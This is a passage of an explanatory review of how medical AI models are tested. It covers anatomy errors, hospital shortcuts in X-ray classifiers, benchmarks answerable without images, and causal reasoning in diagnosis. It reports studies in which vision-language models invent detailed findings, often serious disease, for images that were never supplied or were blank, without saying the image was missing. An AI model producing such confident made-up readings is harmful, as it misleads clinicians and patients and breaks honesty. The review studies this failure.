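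The researchers then put a letter marker on each of the two organs. GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time when the question gave the organs' names along with the letters, and more than 85% of the time when it gave only the letters. The model could judge relative position fairly well, but the organs' names made it less accurate.

GPT-4o's answers to the left-right questions about unmarked slices help explain this. They matched the image 51% of the time and the normal layout of the body 76% of the time, so the model seems to have answered mostly from its knowledge of typical anatomy. Some of the mismatch with the image could come from GPT-4o taking "right" to mean the patient's right, as is normal in radiology, although the prompt told the models to go by the image. Pixtral showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The other two models, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, had trouble even with markers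 on a blank white background, so their failures may have little to do with anatomy. All four models are now old.

Rotated scans are artificial, but a chest X-ray flipped from left to right looks like that of a real patient with situs inversus, a complete mirror-image arrangement of the organs that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 people. *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Hashmi, Saeed and Lippert, 2026) shows examples in which an earlier model, RadVLM, marks the wrong structures on a flipped X-ray. The AnatomiX model, trained to locate 36 structures before answering, marks the right ones. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

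Akash and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Models Reason About Anatomy?*, looked for the source of such errors in the image encoder, the part of a VLM that turns a picture into numbers. They trained small add-on networks to answer questions from the encoder's output, and tested 13 combinations of encoder and add-on. Ten of the 13 correctly identified which of two organs was further left more than 96% of the time on new scans from the dataset they had trained on. On a different collection of CT scans, all 13 scored between 49% and 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Akash and colleagues conclude that the high scores came from remembering where organs usually lie.

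A more mundane explanation may be that the new collection stored its images at a different angle. That could also be why several combinations did much worse than guessing on that collection when asked a separate question about which way up the slice was. A system that fails on rotated images is still not measuring positions properly, but that is a different problem from relying on typical anatomy.

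Another of their questions, which kidney looked larger or whether they were about the same size, doesn't have this difficulty. No textbook can answer that for a particular patient, and a doctor may need to know because a narrowed artery can shrink one kidney. All 13 combinations scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, even on the original dataset. The answers used for scoring may be somewhat unreliable, since a single slice can cut the two kidneys at different heights.

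Akash and colleagues also asked four small open VLMs, including Google's MedGemma, the left-right questions, and all four scored about 50%. It is unclear whether the best current models still have this problem. *SPARC-Rad* (Tripathi, Seker and colleagues, 2026) provides 300 questions about the identity and position of structures in healthy people's scans. These would be a good way to find out, but the paper reports no model scores.

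### Small samples, rare variants and purpose-built tools

The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with a sample of only a hundred unusual images. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score on them runs from 38% to 50%, and the students' runs from 79% to 87%. Results for single variants are much less certain because some have only a few images. The question about the tip of the heart, for instance, has four unusual ones. The overall score also depends on which variants Mayer and colleagues chose, so it doesn't estimate how often a model would fail on new patients with unusual anatomy. For CT and MRI, they used single slices, whereas a radiologist can scroll through the whole scan.

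Situs inversus is rare, but other variants are common. In *VERIDAH*, Möller, Schoen and colleagues (2026) studied MRI scans of 6,291 people from a large German health study and found that 5.8% had one vertebra too many or too few in the chest section of the spine, and 9.7% did in the lower back. At these rates, a hospital that scans 50 spines a day would see several of these patients every day.

The most important limitation is that Mayer and colleagues tested only VLMs, four of them designed for medicine. Hospitals can also use segmentation tools, which outline organs on a scan rather than answer questions. Some of these tools work well on unusual bodies. *TotalSegmentator* (2022) describes one that produced accurate outlines for a patient with no spleen and another with an extra, transplanted kidney.

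Other tools have had trouble with unusual kidney anatomy. *VIBESegmentator* (2024) reports that both tools it compared made errors on horseshoe kidneys. The tool in *MRSegmentator* (2024) sometimes labelled part of the colon as a kidney in patients who had had a kidney removed. In *Kidney segmentation in neck-to-knee body MRI of 40,000 UK Biobank participants* (2020), the developers excluded fused kidneys from their data and accepted that their tool would fail on them.

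Most people have five vertebrae in the lower back, and many AI tools that label vertebrae have no label for a sixth. According to *CTSpinoPelvic1K* (2026), when a patient has six, such a tool has to shift every label by one level or merge two vertebrae into one. A surgeon who relied on those labels could operate on the wrong vertebra.

Möller and colleagues built a tool that labels vertebrae and allows for one more or one fewer than usual in the chest and lower back. It makes several predictions about each vertebra, including which section of the spine it belongs to and whether it is the last one in that section. It then picks the sequence of labels that best fits these predictions, with no penalty for an unusual count. During training, they showed the tool each unusual spine four times as often as a normal one.

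On CT scans, the tool labelled every vertebra correctly in 99.2% of patients, compared with 77.3% for existing models. The researchers added extra unusual spines to the test set, so the older models would probably do better than 77% in ordinary use. The result still suggests that developers can correct a model's bias toward normal anatomy if they know which variants to prepare for. The new tool would presumably mislabel a spine with seven vertebrae in the lower back, because its rules allow at most six.

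## Correct answers that do not come from the patient's image

A model that defaults to typical anatomy can be right about most patients without using their scans. It can also be right because of a shortcut, a cue that isn't medical evidence.

Developers often train a model on part of an image collection and test it on the rest. Shortcuts that work on the training images also work on the test images, so a model that relies on them can still score well, and its score may fall only when it is tested at another hospital. A VLM can also use the wording of the question as a shortcut and answer correctly without using the image.

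### Classifiers that learned the hospital

Marcus and Little's portable X-ray machine example was hypothetical, but researchers had already found something similar. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The labels marked pneumonia on 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but about 1% of the NIH's.

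AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients only by hospital gave 0.861. When the classifier was tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

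Another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was causing the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the classifier had an AUC of 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals and lowered it to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

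During the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this kind of classifier in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on outside data. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed its output more than swapping random patches of the same size.

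DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, the network could use sex as a cue in both.

Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays and found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in the one released by computer scientists. The three curated by medical professionals didn't have these shortcuts. Simply adding more data may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which names shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models a year into the pandemic.

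### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

VLMs can even describe an image that doesn't exist. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without the images. The questions covered 20 categories, several of them medical, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, more than 60% of a model's replies neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The researchers counted these replies as mirages.

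The replies were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a standard report of a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke on the left side of the brain. When the researchers asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the setup. The researchers used developer interfaces and found that mirages were less common in the companies' consumer apps, but adding a line that said the message had an attachment brought them back. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

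The invented findings skewed towards serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. They ran this test on only one model, with a prompt that falsely stated that an image was attached. Hospital software could easily create the same situation if it recorded an image as attached when the upload had failed.

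### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six existing tests and compared each model's accuracy with and without them:

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, got 61.5% of the questions right on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. Without the images it still got 43.8% right, so its mirage score was 71%. Each of the four models tested had an average mirage score between 70% and 80%.

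These figures are inflated because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that got 75% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. The study also reports that every model's accuracy without the images was greater than the accuracy the images added. On a yes-or-no test, guessing would be enough to produce this result, since it gives 50% and the images can add at most another 50 points. MicroVQA has five options per question, so guessing would give about 20%. If we subtract that from both of GPT-5.1's scores, the ratio falls from 71% to 57%, which is still high.

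The researchers trained a small language model that can't process images, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On ReXVQA questions it had not been trained on, the model beat all the leading VLMs, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model had been trained on a huge number of questions from the same test, so it could learn which wordings and options tended to go with the right answer. Its result doesn't mean it was better at radiology. Since a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without reading X-rays, a high score on it is very weak evidence that a system can read them.

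### Imagining an image and being told to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image and saying nothing about it. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

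The researchers suggest that when a prompt implies there is an image, the model describes a likely one and answers from that description, which may draw on hidden patterns in how such questions are written. When told to guess, it seems to rely more cautiously on what the question states. This explanation is speculative. The comparison used a single model, and the instruction to guess also asked for reasons, so the change in accuracy could have a simpler cause. Whatever the cause, designers who test their questions by telling a model to guess will underestimate how many it can answer without the image.

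### Blank images and mismatched ones

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, chose 60 questions from an Italian exam for doctors that seemed to require an image. They asked four models each question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy hardly changed with the blank image, falling from 83.7% to 81.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82.8% to 77.2% and GPT-5-mini's from 88.0% to 79.5%. The models often described findings in the blank images, including details of heart tracings that weren't there.

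GPT-4o's accuracy fell much further, from 83.2% to 55.3%. Felizzi and colleagues take this as the strongest evidence of visual grounding, but they report that the drop occurred largely because GPT-4o refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank image, but it doesn't show how well the model uses a real image.

Some of the questions didn't need their image. One described a skin growth so fully that GPT-4o diagnosed it correctly without the photograph. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, but the researchers didn't check for this.

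*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter set of 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, which clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many consisted of little more than a request for the diagnosis. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell to 20%, so its earlier above-chance score had probably come from familiar combinations of options or from memorized questions. With the images, the same change raised its accuracy to 91%.

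*The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bones and Joints benchmark, a test of orthopaedics and sports medicine. Of its 1,245 questions, 230 come from Chinese medical exams and the rest from 203 patients at eight hospitals. The best models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but the best vision-language models scored below 60% on open questions that combined text and images.

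That comparison changes two things at once, because the questions with scores above 90% were text-only as well as multiple-choice. Other results suggest that images were a large part of the difficulty. On multiple-choice questions about a scan, the VLMs scored between 20% and 40%, and guessing would give 20%. Text-only models given a radiologist's written report instead of the scan did better on open diagnosis questions than the VLMs did with the scan. One of them, MedGPT, got 83% right.

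Wang and colleagues also paired patients' notes with scans of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with an MRI of a shoulder, and asked for a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, pointing out the mismatch in 35% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 9%. The models had an image but mostly answered as if it matched the notes. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at this.

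### Do models ignore the images they are given?

A high score without images shows that a test measures visual ability poorly, but not that a model ignores images when it has them. Suppose a question describes the smoker's cough, fever and crackling, and asks what his X-ray probably shows. A radiologist could answer "pneumonia" without the X-ray, but she would still look at it if she had it. Answering from the symptoms wouldn't be a shortcut, because they are medical evidence. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images.

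*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when an image is present, a model's output alone can't show whether the model used it. A better test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they present as evidence of brittle reliance on learned pairings between images and answers. But the result also shows that GPT-5 was using the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answers both times, and no answer could be right for both images, so its two scores couldn't add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's scores add up to 135%, so it must have answered at least 35% of the questions correctly with both images.

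In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with questions that are not publicly available. They gave three models 94 questions from the 2025 exam with the right images, with no images, and with images from another question. The table shows how many each model got right.

| | Right images | No images | Another question's images |
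|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 73 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 71 |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly benefited from the right images. On a larger set of 327 questions from four years of the exam, the right images raised its score from 243 to 279. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved on the larger set, from 230 to 251. GPT-5.1 went from 234 to 244, which could be chance. Even without images, Gemini 3 Pro got 77% of the 2025 questions right, compared with an average of 72% for five newly certified radiologists who had the images. The radiologists reconstructed their answers three months after the exam, so their figure is approximate. Memorization probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, because the model's training data ended before the exam took place.

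Asadi and colleagues took another approach and removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. With the images restored, the three models got 67% to 73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right, so they were using the images on that test. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, they got 39% to 52%, also well above the 20% expected from guessing. On MicroVQA, they got only 15% to 23%. Either the models made little use of the microscope images or they couldn't interpret them well enough to answer the remaining questions.

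How much a model uses images therefore depends on the model and the type of question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation based on training. During training, a model incurs a penalty, called the loss, that is larger when it gives the correct answer a lower probability. They prove that the lowest average loss without the image exceeds the lowest with it by

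I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, V is the image, Q is the question and H is uncertainty. The formula measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose many training questions are about whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the answer is "yes" 95% of the time. A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits, while a model that reads every X-ray perfectly has a loss of zero. If only half the answers were "yes", the lowest average loss possible without using the X-ray would be 1 bit. Training therefore pushes a model much less strongly to use the image when the answers are predictable. In the ten sets of questions that Ahmed and colleagues studied, having the image improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

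Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so a model sees no examples of declining to answer unless developers add some. Recent models still answer when they don't have the right image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, questions with the right image, a blank one or an unrelated one. Every model answered at least 76% of the time when the image was blank or unrelated, and the weakest almost always did. The stronger models did better if the prompt asked them to decide whether the image was relevant before answering.

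Software can also check for mirages by asking a model the same question with and without the image and comparing the answers. Asadi and colleagues report that a system using checks like this eliminated mirages in a set of heart-imaging models without making their diagnoses less accurate. But the comparison is hard to interpret when the patient's history already points to the right diagnosis, because the answers should then agree.

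One question in the Japanese exam was about a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst that contained a suspicious lump. All the models Miki and colleagues tested chose the correct diagnosis, a benign cyst. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention the lump, which was the main reason to suspect cancer, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Both got full marks, and a doctor would have to look at the scan herself to notice that they had left out the lump.

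## Physiology: cause and effect in diagnosis

A finding can be associated with a disease that doesn't cause it. Yellow-stained fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, so cleaning the fingers won't lower the risk of cancer. By contrast, pneumonia causes the crackling in the smoker's chest by filling part of the lung with fluid.

The difference between cause and correlation may not matter for guessing who has a disease, since stained fingers are real evidence about cancer. It matters when someone has to predict what a treatment will do, or when a patient differs from the people in the data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average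 blood sugar over recent months. An association question is whether older smokers tend to have a higher HbA1c. An intervention question is what will happen to a patient's HbA1c if she quits smoking, and a counterfactual question is whether it would be lower today if she had never smoked. Researchers can answer the association question directly from patient records. They usually can't settle the other two from records without assumptions about causes, because smokers also differ from non-smokers in diet, exercise and much else.

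### The model that learned asthma was protective

In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

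Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die without it, compared with 11% of other patients (the 5% and 20% are invented). A model that gives a patient with asthma a 5% risk is right as long as she gets the usual intensive care. But if the hospital uses that figure to send her home, she loses that care and her risk rises to 20%. This error comes from treating an association as a cause. Measuring the model's accuracy on more past patients wouldn't reveal it, because those patients got intensive care too.

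The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each risk factor. The team chose logistic regression anyway. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could see the weight and change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they were more worried that a network might contain similar mistakes nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women, who may also get extra care.

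Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it learned the same thing about asthma. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspect a similar explanation for both.

Doctors on the original project worked out the reason for the asthma rule when they saw it, according to Caruana's AAAS talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. This supports the idea that experts can catch such errors, but these doctors could read the rule itself. A doctor who saw only a patient's low risk score might never guess that asthma had lowered it.

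### When a normal reading is a bad sign

Physiology can also change what a single test result means. Bicarbonate in the blood neutralizes acid, while carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic. In metabolic acidosis, acid builds up for some reason other than poor breathing, such as uncontrolled diabetes or kidney failure, and bicarbonate falls. The body responds by breathing harder, which removes carbon dioxide and makes the blood less acidic than it would otherwise be. Doctors use Winters' formula to work out how far the carbon dioxide pressure should fall:

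expected carbon dioxide pressure (mmHg) = 1.5 × bicarbonate (mmol/L) + 8, give or take 2

Suppose a patient's bicarbonate is 10 (normal is 22 to 26) and his carbon dioxide pressure is 40 (normal is 35 to 45). A program that compares each result with its normal range would flag only the bicarbonate. But someone with this much acid in his blood should be breathing hard enough to lower his carbon dioxide pressure to about 23. A reading of 40 means that his breathing is failing to compensate, perhaps because he is exhausted or sedated, or has lung disease.

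The standard equation linking these values gives a pH of about 7.26 at a carbon dioxide pressure of 23 and 7.02 at a pressure of 40. The normal range is 7.35 to 7.45, and a lower pH means more acidic blood. The patient may need a ventilator even though his carbon dioxide result looks normal.

Doctors call a combination like this a mixed disorder, and Merck Manuals' *Acid-Base Disorders* warns that the values in one may be "deceptively normal". The textbook Harrison's, under *Mixed Disorders*, gives the example of a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis who is also vomiting. The ketoacidosis lowers bicarbonate and the vomiting raises it, so the bicarbonate level can be close to normal even though the patient has two serious problems.

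A program can apply Winters' formula in one line of code, without a model of the body. Knowing physiology helps in judging when the formula applies. For instance, if a ventilator is doing all of a patient's breathing, a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 mmHg may only mean that someone needs to change the ventilator's settings.

*Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* (Gulen, Gözden and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with three intensive care doctors on blood results from 50 real patients. The model also received each patient's history, examination findings and ventilator settings. An expert panel supplied the reference diagnoses. The doctors were right in 41 cases and GPT-4o in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. But the doctors recognized 23 of the 24 mixed disorders, while GPT-4o recognized 15 and called 4 others normal, a mistake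 the doctors never made. The doctors wrongly diagnosed a mixed disorder in 7 of the 26 patients without one, compared with 3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was right in 21 of those 26 simpler cases and the doctors in 18.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Performance of LLM-Assisted Arterial Blood Gas Interpretation*, Ayala-De la Cruz, Arenas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) had three medical students put 200 cases to three chatbots, with one student using each chatbot. They measured agreement with specialists using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappas were 0.88 to 0.95 for naming the main disorder, but fell to between 0.61 and 0.65 when the chatbots also had to identify any second disorder. In another round months later, the chatbots did only the arithmetic and the students interpreted the results, and the kappas rose to between 0.81 and 0.91. This suggests that the chatbots'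 difficulty was mostly in interpreting the numbers, though practice and software updates between the rounds may explain part of the improvement.

In the pilot test, when a patient had low albumin, a blood protein, the model attributed it to chronic liver disease and suggested respiratory alkalosis, a disorder caused by breathing too much, even when the patient's other results didn't support it. Low albumin is associated with liver disease, which often occurs with respiratory alkalosis, and the model seems to have relied on these associations over the patient's own results. The main study excluded patients with low albumin, so its scores may somewhat overstate the model's ability.

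### Ranking diseases by what they explain

Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, define diagnosis as identifying the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms. They argue that software should rank diseases on this basis, whereas most diagnostic software ranks them by how probable they are given the findings. Under their definition, a disease that can't cause any of the symptoms should score zero however probable it is, and diseases that explain more of the symptoms should score higher.

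One of their two measures is expected disablement, the number of the patient's symptoms that we would expect to disappear if we cured the disease and changed nothing else:

expected disablement of D = Σ |S₊ \ S′₊| × P(S′ | E, do(D = F))

Here E is the evidence about the patient and S₊ is the set of symptoms he has. S′ is one possible state of his symptoms after the cure, and S′₊ is the set still present in that state. The bars denote the number of symptoms that have gone, and do(D = F) means making the disease absent. The sum runs over every possible S′. Curing a disease the patient doesn't have changes nothing, so the result is the probability that he has the disease multiplied by the number of symptoms a cure would remove if he has it.

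Richens and colleagues give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common in people like him but is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. Angina, chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, is a better explanation. The two rankings below use invented numbers.

| | Probability that he has it | Symptoms a cure would remove, if he has it | Expected disablement |
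|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Angina | 40% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Ranking by probability puts emphysema first, and ranking by expected disablement puts angina first. A doctor would still want to know about the emphysema, but treating it would do little to relieve the symptoms that brought the patient in.

The other measure, expected sufficiency, is the number of symptoms we would expect to remain if we removed every cause except the disease in question. The two measures gave almost identical results.

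To test the idea, the researchers used 1,671 written cases and 44 doctors, each of whom diagnosed at least 50 cases. The doctors could list as many diseases as they liked for each case, and the software returned a list of the same length. An answer counted as correct if the true disease was on the list. The doctors averaged 71.4%, the ranking by probability 72.5% and the causal ranking 77.3%. The causal ranking beat 32 of the doctors, tied with one and lost to 11. (The text of the paper says 12, which would make 45 doctors.)

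Both rankings used the same underlying model of diseases and symptoms, so the improvement must have come from changing the question. Accuracy for the top-ranked disease rose by only 2.5%, but the gains were larger further down the list, which matters for deciding what else to test for. The causal method placed the true disease higher in 25% of cases and lower in 2%, and it helped most with rare diseases.

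The result is good evidence for using causal knowledge when a system has it, but it doesn't show how a system could acquire it. Doctors and epidemiologists built the disease model, including which diseases cause which symptoms. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that data alone generally can't answer counterfactual questions. The cases were also simulated, and the researchers worked with Babylon Health, which developed diagnostic software.

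### Tests of whether LLMs reason about causes

LLMs don't come with a causal diagram that experts have checked, so researchers have to infer from a model's answers whether it reasons about causes. Few tests are designed for this. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews recent benchmarks and finds that most measure the quality, safety, completeness or usefulness of an answer, not whether the reasoning follows the body's mechanisms.

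Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) designed one of the more demanding tests in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* They started from a database that describes how drugs work as chains of causes. For a common type of blood pressure drug, the chain would be roughly that the drug blocks an enzyme, the body makes less of a hormone called angiotensin II, blood vessels relax and blood pressure falls. They then removed, reversed or added a link and asked models whether the drug would still work. A model is unlikely to have read about these imaginary changes, so it can't simply recall the answer.

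Some prompts included the normal chain, and others required the model to recall it. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column covers questions in which the model had to recall the chain and the researchers had removed or reversed a link in the middle.

| | Chain supplied | Chain recalled | Chain recalled, middle link broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| o3 | 95% | 71% | 25% |
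| o4-mini | 97% | 76% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 77% | 41% |

Even small models did well in the first column. When they had the facts, they could usually work out the effect of a change they had almost certainly never seen, which is hard to explain as recall of familiar cases.

The low scores in the last column overstate the failure. The models most often answered that the drug would be partially blocked, when the database implied that it would stop working or make the disease worse. Sometimes the models were right, because the drug also worked in a way that the database left out. For example, angiotensin II also makes the body retain salt, so the blood pressure drug would still do some good if the hormone no longer narrowed the blood vessels. Accepting "partially blocked" as correct raises o3's score to about 85%, but some of these answers were plainly wrong, so the true scores are somewhere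 in between. In one question, an antibiotic increased the activity of a bacterial protein that it normally suppresses, and o4-mini suggested that a higher dose might be needed.

Bhasuran and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 and a small Llama model 99 questions about common blood tests, a third of them at each of Pearl's levels. Of the 66 answers at each level, most of the four medically trained raters accepted 60 about interventions, 54 about counterfactuals and 45 about associations. These are good scores, but a model could answer many of the questions from recall because they were about well-known effects, such as whether quitting smoking lowers HbA1c. GPT-4 could also have relied on recall when it correctly inferred which of two things causes the other in a dataset about nerve pain, a success that Sim and Chen cite.

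Another approach is to write pairs of nearly identical cases in which changing one or a few findings changes the diagnosis. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built 5,383 such pairs and tested 17 systems. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly but got both right in only 16% of pairs. When it was right about the original, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case 52% of the time. In more than a third of its errors, its reasoning didn't mention the key symptom.

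Four doctors checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them, so most of the pairs seem to be sound. But the researchers had chosen original cases in which the correct disease and its closest rival were almost equally probable. A model that simply favoured one of the two diseases could be right about the original and wrong about the altered version. Some of the failures may therefore come from models that got the original right by chance.

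For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, each with an original and an altered version, in the patient's or parent's own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 82% of the original cases correctly and got both cases right in 61% of pairs. GPT-5.4 scored 77% and 58%. Adewuyi and colleagues describe the failures as a tendency to stick with the original diagnosis, but their measure counts any wrong answer to the altered case, even if it differs from the original diagnosis. In one setup, GPT-4o was wrong on 39% of the altered cases whose originals it had got right, and on 40% of all the altered cases. Getting the original right made almost no difference to its error rate, so the altered cases may just have been harder.

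In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change to each that would make a chosen wrong answer correct. When a question asked for the dose of a blood thinner for a patient weighing 50 kg, MedGemma 27B doubled the patient's weight, which correctly doubled the dose. In a question about bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, which made no difference to the answer. Only 228 of the 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma did best, at 63%, although it answered 87% of the original questions correctly. These results are weak evidence, because an LLM judged the changes and no clinician checked them, and the researchers picked the target answers without regard to whether a small change could make them correct.

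There is little evidence on the newest models. The most recent models in any of these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The drug mechanism test is especially worth repeating because its weakest results came from 2024 and 2025 models that had to recall the mechanism themselves.

### Doctors also diagnose by pattern

One objection is that these tests hold AI to a standard that doctors often don't meet. A doctor who sees a typical shingles rash recognizes it without thinking about how the virus travels along a nerve. MedEinst is named after the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to keep using a familiar method when a simpler one would work, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins described in 1942. In Richens and colleagues' study, the average doctor did no better than software that ranked diseases by probability alone.

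The usual reply is that doctors can reason from physiological mechanisms when a case doesn't fit a familiar pattern. Medical training encourages this. According to *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), doctors learn to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent or different. The intensive care doctors' success with mixed disorders is consistent with this kind of reasoning. However, they could also have learned to recognize mixed disorders as a pattern, since almost half of the patients in that study had one.

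Knowing the mechanism helps only if the doctor notices that something doesn't fit and has time to think about it. The tests of paired cases can't show how often that happens, because neither MedEinst nor MamaBench reports how doctors would do on the same cases. LLMs can also reason from a mechanism when a prompt supplies one, as the drug study found. The doctor's advantage, if she has one, may be that she is better at noticing when she needs to reason from the mechanism.

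## Clinical reasoning: working through a case

Clinical reasoning is how a doctor works out what is wrong with a patient while much of the information is still missing. She forms hypotheses, chooses questions and tests that could tell them apart, revises them as answers come in, and decides when she knows enough to act. An AI system that names the right disease from a complete set of facts has done only a small part of this work.

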